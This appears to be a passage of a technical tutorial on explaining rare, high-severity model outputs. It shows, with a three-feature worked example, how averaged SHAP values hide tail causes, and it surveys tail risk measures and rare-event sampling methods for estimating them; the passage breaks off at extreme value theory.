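# Attributing rare, high-severity model outputs to input features

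## What average-based attribution explains and what it misses

Feature attribution methods divide a number that a model produces among the inputs that went into it. A model here is any function $f$ that takes several inputs and returns one number. For example, a credit model turns a borrower's income and payment history into a probability of default, and a hospital model turns blood tests into a risk of death. Each input variable is a feature. If the input is text, a feature can be one part of it, such as a sentence of a prompt to a language model. An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much of some stated quantity is due to it. That quantity is usually a single prediction, but it can also be a measure of how bad the model's worst outputs are.

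Suppose the output is a severity, a number that grows as the outcome gets worse, such as money lost or a grader's score for how dangerous an answer is. Many systems have low severity nearly all the time and very high severity once in a while. These rare outputs are tail events. An analyst defines them either as outputs whose severity exceeds a fixed threshold or as a fixed share of the most severe outputs, such as the worst 1%. The probability of exceeding the threshold is called the exceedance probability.

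Banks describe the tail of their losses with two measures that appear in the Bank for International Settlements' market-risk terminology. Value-at-risk, a quantile of the losses, is the worst loss expected over a given period at a chosen confidence level. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond value-at-risk. If 1,000 outputs are ranked by severity, the 99% quantile is the level that only the ten worst exceed, and the expected shortfall is the average severity of those ten.

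The most popular attribution methods explain how a prediction differs from the average prediction. This is sensible, but summarizing these explanations over ordinary cases can rank the features that cause extreme outputs at the bottom. A model with three features is enough to show how this happens.

### The Shapley value

The methods rest on an idea from cooperative game theory, in which players must divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for the division in 1953. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the worth the player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition.

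For a model, the features take the place of the players. The rule needs a value function $v$, which states what any set $S$ of features is worth when the others are absent. With $N$ for the set of all features and $|S|$ for the number of features in $S$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

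The difference on the right is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the set $S$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) presents the fraction in front of it in terms of adding features one at a time in random order. Of the $|N|!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!$ place exactly the members of $S$ before $i$, so the fraction is the probability that $S$ is the set of features added before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what a feature adds, over all orders. With three features, there are six orders. A given feature comes first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other features.

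Shapley's rule owes its standing to a theorem that it is the only rule with four properties. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) lists them. The attributions sum to the worth of all features together minus the worth of none (completeness). Two features that always add the same amount get the same attribution. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. If a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. However, the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, and Sundararajan and Najmi catalogue several choices of $v$ that lead to different answers for the same prediction. The dispute is largely about what should stand in for an absent feature.

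### SHAP and its usual summary

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made one particular choice and named the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. To explain the prediction for an input $x$, they set

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

the output to expect from someone who knows the features in $S$ and nothing about the others. With no features known, this is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is $f(x)$. By completeness, then, the SHAP values of an input sum to its prediction minus the average prediction:

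$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

Most software fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, call this the marginal version and distinguish it from the conditional version above. The two are the same when the features are statistically independent, as they are in the example below.

SHAP values describe a single input, so measuring how much a feature matters to the model as a whole requires combining its values across many inputs. A plain average doesn't work because each $v(S)$ averages to the mean prediction over the whole distribution of inputs, which makes every feature's SHAP values average to zero. The usual solution is mean absolute SHAP, $E|\phi_i(X)|$, which is the average amount by which a feature moves the prediction, up or down.

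By default, the most widely used SHAP software takes a feature's global importance to be its mean absolute SHAP value over all the given samples, according to its *bar plot* page. Whitehouse and colleagues name this measure, along with the mean squared value, as one of the two most common global summaries. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of the models that score answers during language model training, uses it to extend its analysis from single pairs of answers to the whole dataset. The practice has less theory behind it than its popularity suggests, and *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes it as a heuristic use of a method built for single predictions.

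### A model with three features

Let severity be

$$f = x_1 + 100\,x_2 x_3.$$

The feature $x_1$ is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The features $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and all three features are independent. Here $x_1$ could represent a common nuisance, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ two rare faults that cause great harm only when they occur together.

Both faults occur together ($x_2 = x_3 = 1$) with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The output is then 100 or 110; otherwise it is 0 or 10. The mean output is 6, with 5 from $x_1$ and 100 × 0.01 = 1 from the product. The 99% quantile is 10, and the average over the worst 1% of cases is 105.

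The row $(10, 1, 1)$ has output 110, and the expected output before we know any of its features is 6. If we learn the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, learning that $x_1 = 10$ raises the expected output to 11, so $x_1$ adds 5. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the chance of a double fault from 0.01 to 0.1 and the expected output to 20, so $x_2$ adds 9. Learning that $x_3 = 1$ makes the double fault certain and adds the remaining 90. If we learn $x_3$ before $x_2$, $x_3$ adds 9 and $x_2$ adds 90, while $x_1$ adds 5 in every order. SHAP averages these contributions over all six orders. Each fault precedes the other in three of them, so each gets (9 + 90)/2 = 49.5. The SHAP values of the row are 5, 49.5 and 49.5, and they sum to 104, which is 110 − 6.

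The other rows work the same way. The value for $x_1$ is always $x_1 - 5$, that is, +5 or −5. For the faults, the expected product term is 1 when neither is known, $10x_2$ or $10x_3$ when one is known, and $100x_2x_3$ when both are. Averaging the two possible orders gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(10x_2 - 1) + (100x_2x_3 - 10x_3)\bigr],$$

and the same expression for $\phi_3$ with the subscripts exchanged. There are four cases.

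| $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Probability | SHAP value of $x_2$ | SHAP value of $x_3$ | Probability × absolute value, for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 4.5 | −5.5 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | −5.5 | 4.5 | 0.495 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.405 |

The last column sums to 1.8, so mean absolute SHAP is 5.0 for $x_1$ and 1.8 for each of $x_2$ and $x_3$. The feature $x_1$ therefore ranks first, even though it can't raise the output above 10 on its own, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie for last, even though every output of 100 or more depends on them.

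### Where the tail disappears

In the row $(10, 1, 1)$, the SHAP values assign nearly all of the attribution to the two faults, but averaging over all rows hides this. A value of 49.5 that occurs once in a hundred rows adds only 0.495 to the mean, less than a tenth of the mean for $x_1$, which moves the output by 5 points in every row. Most of the 1.8 for $x_2$ comes from rows without an extreme output. Averaged over only the extreme rows, the values are 5 for $x_1$ and 49.5 for each fault.

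The mean absolute SHAP ranking is correct for someone who wants to guess a typical output, because $x_1$ is the most useful feature to know for that purpose. But it can mislead people who read it as a general list of which features matter. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that practitioners routinely discard features that score low. In the example, discarding both faults and replacing them with their average effect leaves the model $x_1 + 1$. This model has an error of only 1 in 99% of cases, but it can never produce an output above 11.

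Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that even a score of exactly zero does not prove that a feature has no effect. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring, but the software also evaluates the model at points off the ring, and the model's values at those points cancel the feature's influence everywhere on the ring. They propose shuffling each column of the data before computing the scores, so that the features vary independently. This works well for that problem but does not help with the three-feature model, whose features are already independent and whose faults score 1.8 before and after the shuffle.

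Dilution also occurs in real data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model of the risk of death on 79 features of 14,407 people from an American health survey. They set a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values beside a plot with one dot per person. The dots for many medical tests had long tails to the right, meaning that the test result barely changed the predicted risk for most people but raised it a great deal for a few. Those tests can rank low on the bar chart and still matter most for particular patients, because the mean combines how large an effect is with how often it occurs. In this dataset, the rare effects ran only towards a higher risk of death.

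The same problem occurs in factory inspection. According to a paper on quality control in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), predictable defects are rare in production, so the measurements worth showing to an engineer may be very important in only a few cases, and a global measure of importance may hide them.

A plot with one dot per case is an improvement because it shows outliers, but only for the features it includes. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, the software shows ten features unless the user asks for more, and by default it orders them by mean absolute SHAP. If a model has hundreds of features, the plot can therefore omit those that cause rare, severe outputs. The same page warns that this order plays down rare, high-magnitude impacts, and suggests sorting by the largest absolute value as an alternative. That would put $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, with 49.5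 against 5. But a maximum depends on a single row, so a feature that adds 50 points once in a hundred cases gets the same score as one that does so once in a million, if both events are in the data. The rarer event will usually be absent.

Squaring the values before averaging also gives large effects more weight. Mean squared SHAP is 25 for $x_1$ and 29.25 for each fault, so the faults now place above $x_1$. But this result depends on how often the faults occur. If each fault occurs with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, its value drops to about 6.8 while $x_1$ stays at 25, although every output above 10 still needs both faults. Averaging ranks does not help much either. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* also uses the harmonic mean of a feature's rank within each row. If rank 1 goes to the largest absolute value and tied features share the average of their ranks, $x_1$ gets about 1.1 and each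 fault about 2.2, so the nuisance feature $x_1$ again appears most important.

### A mean is not a risk

Restricting attention to extreme rows removes the dilution, but explaining outputs still differs from explaining risk. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) shows the difference with a portfolio of two parts: an asset whose return varies at random around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a risk-free holding that always returns $r$. With a baseline of zero, an attribution of the portfolio's return gives the holding $r$. An attribution of the risk, measured by the standard deviation, gives the holding zero and the random asset all of $\sigma$, because the holding adds no uncertainty. If $\mu$ is zero, the random asset contributes nothing to the average return but accounts for all the risk.

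SHAP would treat the risk-free holding differently, since it starts from the average prediction and a constant never departs from its own average. Mean absolute SHAP therefore reflects the spread of a feature's contributions, but not the shape of that spread. A feature that moves the output up or down by 1.8 on a coin toss has a mean absolute SHAP of 1.8, and so does a feature that adds 91 points in one case out of a hundred and nothing in the rest.

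Explaining one bad outcome does not explain the risk either. Chen considers two assets with interchangeable patterns of returns, which by symmetry carry equal risk. On the day when the portfolio's loss equals its value-at-risk, one asset may have caused nearly all of the loss, and an attribution of that day's return will assign nearly all of it to that asset. The three-feature model has a milder version of this problem. Its two kinds of extreme row, $(10,1,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, are equally common, but SHAP gives $x_1$ a value of +5 in the first and −5 in the second. Someone who investigated a single incident would conclude that the nuisance feature made matters worse or better, depending on which incident it was.

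Attributing risk requires summarizing the whole distribution of severity in one number, and the choice of number changes the attribution. The model's mean severity is 6, of which the nuisance contributes 5 and the pair of faults contributes 1. Its variance is 124, of which the nuisance contributes 25 and the pair of faults contributes 99. Variance is still an imperfect guide to harm, because it counts unusually mild outputs the same way as unusually severe ones.

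## Choosing the tail quantity to explain

Several numbers can describe the severe end of the distribution, and they measure different things. In the table, $Y = f(X)$ is the severity of a random input $X$, $t$ is a fixed threshold, and $\alpha$ is a level such as 99%. The last column gives the values for the three-feature model, with $t = 50$ and $\alpha$ = 99%.

| Question | Quantity | Three-feature model |
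|---|---|---|
| Why does severity cross the threshold? | Exceedance probability, $p_t = P(Y > t)$ | 0.01 |
| How high is the 99% level? | Quantile, $q_\alpha = \inf\{y : P(Y \le y) \ge \alpha\}$ | 10 |
| How bad are the worst 1% of cases? | Expected shortfall, $ES_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u\,du$ | 105 |
| What makes one tail case worse than another? | Distribution of $Y$ given $Y > t$ | 100 or 110, equally likely |
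| Why did this output occur? | $f(x)$ for one input $x$, against a baseline | 110 for the row $(10,1,1)$, against a mean of 6 |

Engineers mostly ask how likely an output is to exceed the threshold $t$. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice in aerospace and the nuclear industry, where reliability analyses treat a simulated output above $t$ as a failure and estimate its probability. Developers can ask the same question when deciding whether to release a language model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers its estimates of the probability of harmful outputs as a guide to deployment decisions.

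Banks use the quantile and the expected shortfall. Under the market-risk rules of the Bank for International Settlements, banks that use their own models must compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, compares models mainly by their average risk score over the worst 5% of prompts.

The fourth question matters to someone who accepts that failures will happen and wants to limit the damage, such as a flood planner who knows the river will sometimes top the dyke. The last question matters to an incident investigator, who needs scores for a single event.

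### How the three measures differ

Suppose a double fault in the three-feature model added 1,000 to severity instead of 100. The probability of exceeding 50 would still be 0.01 and the 99% quantile would still be 10, but expected shortfall would rise from 105 to 1,005. The first two measures don't depend on how far the worst outputs lie beyond the cut-off. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) makes this point about reliability measures in general, which sort outcomes into categories such as "failed" and "safe" and use only the likelihood of each. This matters little if all failures are about equally severe, as when a satellite is either lost or not.

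The quantile can also change abruptly with the level. In the example, it jumps from 10 to 100 as soon as the level passes 99%. Expected shortfall rises without a jump, from 96.4 at 98.9% to 105 at 99% and 105.6 at 99.1%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that it is always continuous in the level. They also show that the usual estimate of the quantile can fail to converge as the sample grows. In the three-feature model, the estimate at exactly 99% would keep switching between 10 and 100.

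Expected shortfall is easy to miscalculate when many outputs have the same severity, as many will on a scale of 1 to 5. A common shortcut, which *SHARP* uses, averages the severity of every output at or above the quantile. This equals expected shortfall when severity is continuous. In the three-feature model, however, the quantile is 10 and 49.5% of outputs have a severity of exactly 10, so the shortcut averages over more than half of the outputs and returns 11.9 instead of 105. The integral in the table gives the correct value because it counts only as many of the tied outputs as are needed to fill the worst 1%.

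### Subadditivity

A risk measure $\rho$ is subadditive if combining two sources of severity $A$ and $B$ never produces more risk than the two have separately:

$$\rho(A + B) \le \rho(A) + \rho(B).$$

*Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015) calls subadditivity the key property that distinguishes expected shortfall from the quantile.

Two independent faults are enough to show how the quantile can fail. Suppose each occurs with probability 0.9% and causes a loss of 100. Each fault alone has a 99% quantile of 0, because it occurs less than 1% of the time. But at least one of them occurs in about 1.8% of cases, so the 99% quantile of the total is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate quantiles. The expected shortfall of each fault is 90, and that of the total is about 101, which is less than the sum of 180. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool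 for Financial Risk Management* gives a similar example with two bonds, and notes that the quantile is subadditive when losses follow a normal distribution. Subadditivity therefore tends to fail when losses are rare and large, which is when people want a tail measure.

To see why expected shortfall passes, suppose we have 1,000 cases and add up $A + B$ over the ten where the total is worst. The $A$ part of this sum can't exceed the sum of $A$ over its own ten worst cases, and the same goes for $B$. Dividing by ten shows that the expected shortfall of $A + B$ is at most the expected shortfall of $A$ plus that of $B$. The argument fails for the quantile because it is the value in a single case, not an average over the worst cases.

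Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, consider subadditivity so basic that they refuse to call a measure without it a risk measure. Their practical worry is a bank that sets aside capital for each branch according to that branch's own risk and finds that the total does not cover the bank. Attribution has a related difficulty when it must divide 100 points of risk between two faults that each have none alone. However, subadditivity concerns sources that add up, such as the assets in a portfolio, or $x_1$ and the product term in the three-feature model. It does not directly apply to $x_2$ and $x_3$, which multiply.

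Expected shortfall is more sensitive to outliers than a quantile is. *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 result of Cont and colleagues that subadditivity, a property of expected shortfall, conflicts with robustness to outliers. If a grader mistakenly records one severity of 10,000 among the ten worst of 1,000 outputs, the estimated expected shortfall rises by roughly 1,000, while the quantile barely moves. Expected shortfall is therefore a poor choice if nobody has checked the severity score at the top end.

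### Causes of crossing and causes of severity

Reliability engineers distinguish target sensitivity analysis from conditional sensitivity analysis. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018) defines target analysis as measuring the influence of inputs on whether the output enters a critical region, with the inputs free to take all their possible values. Conditional analysis measures their influence within that region and ignores everything outside it. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) expresses the difference through the variable under study. A target analysis replaces severity with an indicator that equals 1 if $f(X) > t$ and 0 otherwise, while a conditional analysis keeps severity but restricts the data to cases where $f(X)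 > t$.

Raguet and Marrel warn that target and conditional analyses can give very different answers, and in the three-feature model the answers are exact opposites. With a threshold of 50, an output crosses only if both faults occur. The chance of crossing rises from 1% to 10% when $x_2 = 1$, but $x_1$ has no effect on it, so a target analysis attributes crossing entirely to the faults. Both faults are present in every output above the threshold, so severity there depends only on $x_1$, which makes it either 100 or 110. A conditional analysis therefore attributes the variation in severity entirely to $x_1$. An engineer who wants fewer failures should work on the faults, but if the faults are taken as given, changing $x_1$ is the only way to make failures milder.

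The oldest target method that Raguet and Marrel describe dates from 1980, when Spear and Hornberger compared each input's distribution inside the critical region with its distribution outside. In the example, $x_2$ is 1 in every case inside and in one case out of eleven outside, while $x_1$ has the same distribution in both. Later methods divide the variance of the indicator among the inputs. Using Shapley values to do this gives the target Shapley effects. These methods generally identify which inputs affect whether the output falls in the critical region, but not which values of those inputs are responsible.

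Conditional analysis restricts the data, which can make independent inputs dependent. If the threshold is lowered to 5, an output can cross it either because $x_1 = 10$ or because both faults occur. Among the cases that cross, $x_1 = 0$ implies a double fault. A method that assumes independent inputs is therefore unreliable on those cases, even though the original inputs were independent.

### The tail over inputs and the tail for one input

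So far the randomness has come from the inputs, and a fixed function produces a severe output because it receives an unusual input. An outcome can also have a tail because it remains uncertain after the input is known, as next month's rainfall does when the place and season are known. The quantity to explain is then the quantile or expected shortfall of $Y$ given $X = x$, which is a function of $x$ that a neural network can learn to predict.

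For a quantile, training needs only an unusual loss function. At the 99% level, predicting one unit too low costs 0.99 and predicting one unit too high costs 0.01, so the best prediction is one that the outcome exceeds 1% of the time. No such loss function exists for expected shortfall alone. Yu and colleagues get around this in two steps. They first train a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, to predict the quantile $\hat q(x)$. They then compute a substitute outcome for each observation and train another network to predict its mean. For the upper tail, the substitute is equivalent to

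$$\tilde y_i = \hat q(x_i) + \frac{\max\{y_i - \hat q(x_i),\, 0\}}{1 - \alpha}.$$

If $\hat q$ is the true quantile, the mean of $\tilde y$ given $x$ is the expected shortfall. For continuous outcomes, small errors in $\hat q$ barely change this mean, because slightly raising $\hat q$ increases the first term by about as much as it lowers the average of the second. Large outcomes are a bigger problem, because at the 99% level the formula multiplies every excess over $\hat q$ by 100. The second network therefore trains with a loss that grows only linearly for large errors.

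Yu and colleagues applied the method to 647,829 monthly rainfall totals from a grid covering the continental United States. Their model of the worst 1% showed a stronger link between El Niño and winter rainfall in southern California and along the Gulf Coast than a model of the mean, which showed only a weak one. Latitude also mattered more for the tail than for the mean, although longitude ranked first in both.

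Zhang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *ReSGA*, train a single network to predict both the quantile and expected shortfall, using a loss that their true values jointly minimize. The network predicted the worst 5% of monthly returns for US stocks from 153 characteristics of each firm, with a lower average loss than twelve competing models. When they removed groups of characteristics from the test data, five of the thirteen groups accounted for more than 90% of the importance.

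Both importance measures record how much worse predictions become without a feature. Ordinary SHAP, applied directly to the network's output, can help explain why the predicted shortfall is high for a particular input. *Feature Impact Analysis on Top Long-Jump Performances with Quantile Random Forest* (2025) does this with a tree-based model of the 90% quantile. The results can depend heavily on the model, though. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) compared SHAP rankings at the 1% and 5% quantiles and found correlations of 0.58 and 0.83 between two tree-based models, but only 0.18 to 0.24 between either of them and a neural network.

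Suppose that the analyst cannot observe $x_3$ in the three-feature model. A network that predicts the mean from the other two features learns $x_1 + 10x_2$, and mean absolute SHAP is 5 for $x_1$ and 1.8 for $x_2$. A network that predicts the 99% expected shortfall learns $x_1 + 100x_2$, because once the first fault has occurred, the second occurs in all of the worst 1% of outcomes. Mean absolute SHAP is then 5 for $x_1$ and 18 for $x_2$, which reverses their order. But this network's average prediction is 15, while the expected shortfall over all inputs is 105. Its SHAP values explain why one input is riskier than another and do not divide the 105 among the features.

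### What to fix and report

Choosing a tail quantity starts with the severity score. Exceedance probabilities and quantiles depend only on the order of the outputs, so taking logarithms of all severities changes nothing if the threshold changes with them. Expected shortfall is an average, so it also depends on the spacing between scores. *SHARP* averages log-risk scores rather than the risks themselves, and the two averages could rank the same models differently. For text, the score usually comes from a grader, so the spacing partly reflects how the grader assigns scores rather than actual differences in severity.

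The choice of threshold or level needs a reason, because the ranking of features depends on it. In the three-feature model, crossing 5 depends almost entirely on $x_1$, crossing 50 depends only on the faults, and crossing 105 requires all three features. A ranking reported without its threshold therefore omits most of the information.

The distribution of inputs matters just as much. Lowering the probability of each fault from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the 99% expected shortfall from 105 to 33.75, with no change to the model. Test prompts written to provoke failures will likewise give a different tail from a sample of everyday use, and possibly different causes.

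Finally, the report should state whether it treats the unexplained residual as a feature. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that in a linear regression, the variance of the outcome includes the variance of an error term that no input accounts for. A tail quantity can also depend on variation that the visible features don't explain. When $x_3$ is hidden, the mean prediction $x_1 + 10x_2$ has a 99% expected shortfall of 20, compared with 105 for the actual severity. The analyst can attribute the 20 to the two visible features, or add the residual as a third feature and attribute the full 105.

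## Collecting enough tail cases and stating the error

The simplest way to find tail cases is plain sampling: draw inputs at random, run the model on each, and keep the severe outputs. If an output is severe with probability $p$, the share of severe outputs among $n$ draws estimates $p$ with a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of tail cases, so an error of 10% requires about 100 tail cases, however rare they are. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 draws when $p$ is 0.01 and a million when $p$ is 0.0001. Plain sampling may need billions of draws for failures with a probability near one in a billion, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). In the three-feature model, 1,000 draws contain about ten double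 faults, so the error is 31%.

Attribution needs more draws than this, partly because the Shapley formula uses the value of every set of features. There are 8 sets for three features and more than a billion for thirty. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain, software therefore often works with a random sample of sets or orders. Monteiro and colleagues give a rule for the number of orders. If a feature's contribution varies within a range $r$ from one order to another, then

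$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)\,r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders keep the error from sampling orders below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For attributions expressed as shares, $r$ is at most 1, so an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 orders. With thirty features, each order requires 29 sets, or about 21,000 in total. This is far fewer than a billion, but each set has its own tail quantity to estimate.

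Shapley values also average differences between estimates, and each difference includes the errors of both estimates. If two independent estimates each have an error of 10% of $p$, their difference has an error of about 14% of $p$, which is too large to detect a feature that adds only 5% of $p$. Averaging over many feature orders reduces this error less if every comparison uses the same few tail cases.

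### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the tail event common and then corrects for the change:

1. Choose a new input distribution $g$, the proposal, that produces many tail cases.
2. Draw inputs from $g$ and run the model on them.
3. Give each input the weight $w(x) = \pi(x)/g(x)$, where $\pi$ is the original distribution.
4. Add up the weights of the tail cases and divide by the total number of draws.

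The last step gives the estimate

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) > t\}\,w(x_i).$$

In the three-feature model, suppose we draw $x_2$ and $x_3$ as 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1 and leave $x_1$ alone.

| $x_2, x_3$ | Original probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
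| 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 |

A quarter of the draws are now double faults, each with weight 0.04, so the estimate averages 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which is the true rate. The variance per draw is 0.25 × 0.04² − 0.01² = 0.0003, compared with 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for plain sampling. This 33-fold reduction means that 300 draws now give the 10% error that used to take 9,900.

The best proposal would draw only tail cases, in their original proportions. Every draw would then have weight $p$, and the error would be zero, but computing that weight requires already knowing $p$. Adaptive methods instead start from an ordinary sample, fit a new proposal to its most severe cases, and repeat until most draws are tail cases. This gets harder as the number of inputs grows, because a poorly matched proposal can produce a few very large weights.

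### Missing a route to failure

A proposal can be very efficient at finding the failures it was designed for but miss the rest. Suppose the three-feature model has a fourth feature, $x_4$, that equals 1 with probability 0.005 and then adds 100 to severity, whatever the other features are. The probability of exceeding 50 is now 0.01495, and $x_4$ is the only cause in about a third of these cases.

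An analyst who doesn't know about $x_4$ might draw $x_2$ and $x_3$ as 1 with probability 0.9 and leave $x_4$ at its original rate. In 91% of runs of 100 draws, no failure occurs through $x_4$ alone. Such a run typically gives an estimate of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.0005, and the true value is about ten standard errors away. The attribution is even less accurate, because it assigns almost no share of the failures to $x_4$.

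The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. In the remaining runs, a failure through $x_4$ alone has a weight of 1 or 81, compared with about 0.012 for a double fault. A single failure with weight 81 raises the estimate to about 0.8. Averaged over many runs, these rare, huge overestimates balance the underestimates, but someone who runs the procedure once will usually get an underestimate.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that, for a problem with two failure regions and a proposal aimed at one of them, the measured error looks small even when the estimate is far too low. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), shows that a mixture of proposals can have efficiency guarantees if it covers the most likely points of every failure region. For a black-box model, however, nobody may know where all those points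 are.

Taking some of the draws from the original distribution is a partial safeguard. If one draw in five comes from there, no weight can exceed 5, so a newly found failure can't dominate the estimate. But the sample could still miss such a failure. Of 1,000 draws, 200 would come from the original distribution, and only about one of those would fail through $x_4$ alone.

### Shapley effects from importance samples

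Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, use importance sampling to estimate target Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the crossing indicator among the features. They rewrite each feature set's part of that variance as a weighted average over draws from the proposal distribution. One version of their method runs the model again for each feature set. Another reuses the draws from an earlier estimate of the failure probability and fills in the missing combinations from nearby draws, so it needs no new model calls.

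With $N$ pairs of model runs and the ideal proposal, the variance of one of their estimators is at most $p^2/N$. For a set of features that determines failure on its own, the variance of the plain version is at least about $p/N$. When $p$ is 0.0001, the plain version's variance is therefore at least about 10,000 times larger.

They tested the method on three simulated systems. The main tests, summarized below, allowed up to 20,000 model runs per estimate and used 200 repetitions.

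| System | Inputs | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Importance sampling, reusing draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three normal variables | 3 | 0.0049 | Wide spread | Narrow spread around the true values |
| Bending of a beam | 6 | 0.015 | Two leading inputs in the wrong order | Correct order, some bias |
| Spread of a forest fire | 10 | 0.00014 | Almost always near 0 | Small spread, moderate bias |

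Plain sampling could not work on the fire model, since 20,000 draws contain about three failures. Importance sampling worked much better, but even with 100,000 draws, the version that reused draws did not quite reproduce the reference ranking of the fire model's inputs, while the version with new model runs did. With ten inputs, nearby draws are poor substitutes for new runs. At one setting, the estimates often exceeded $10^{40}$ for effects that must lie between 0 and 1.

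Monteiro and colleagues later extended the reuse of draws to thirty inputs. Their method needs only failures, and compares the distribution of each set of features among those failures with its ordinary distribution. In a test with a failure probability of about 0.001, the estimates for individual sets settled after 5,000 to 6,000 failures. Plain sampling would need over 5 million draws to collect that many. By comparison, 100 failures give a 10% error in the failure probability itself.

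### Reaching the tail in steps

Another approach is to split a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 0.0001 is the product of four probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate. The draws that pass one threshold become the starting points for the next. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each stage can make the final estimate very inaccurate.

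Targino, Peters and Shevchenko (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models*, apply this idea to a bank that wants to divide its expected shortfall among its business units. Each unit's part is its average loss in the cases where the bank's total loss exceeds the quantile. The method, sequential Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Draw a set of loss scenarios from the ordinary distribution.
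2. Raise the threshold on the total loss, and move every scenario to a point above it.
3. Reweight the scenarios to correct for the moves.
4. If a few scenarios hold most of the weight, resample them in proportion to their weights. Then perturb the copies, in a way that preserves the target distribution, so that they are not identical.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the level of interest.

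The effective sample size decides when to resample. If the weights $W_j$ sum to 1, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j W_j^2},$$

which equals the number of scenarios when all weights are equal and 1 when a single scenario has all the weight. Targino and colleagues resample when it falls below half the number of scenarios.

In a test with five dependent sources of loss and 250 scenarios, the allocations differed from those of a very large plain simulation by less than 4%. At the 99.9% level, the variance was about 15 times smaller than with plain simulation in one setting, after adjusting for the number of samples. At low levels, plain simulation did better. The test used a quantile estimated from 500 runs of 10 million draws each and treated it as known. Most users can't run that many draws, so error in their quantile estimate will also affect their allocations.

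Moving up in steps works only if moderately severe cases resemble extreme ones, and in the three-feature model they don't. About half of all outputs exceed 5, nearly all of them because $x_1$ is 10. Only 2% of the outputs above 5 also exceed 10, and $x_1 = 10$ doesn't make a double fault more likely. The first step therefore selects for the nuisance feature, and the second is almost as hard as finding extreme cases directly.

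### Extrapolating beyond the data

Sometimes the data contain no cases at the level of interest, and nobody can generate more. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from less extreme cases. For many distributions, the amount by which an output exceeds a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(Y > u + y \mid Y > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

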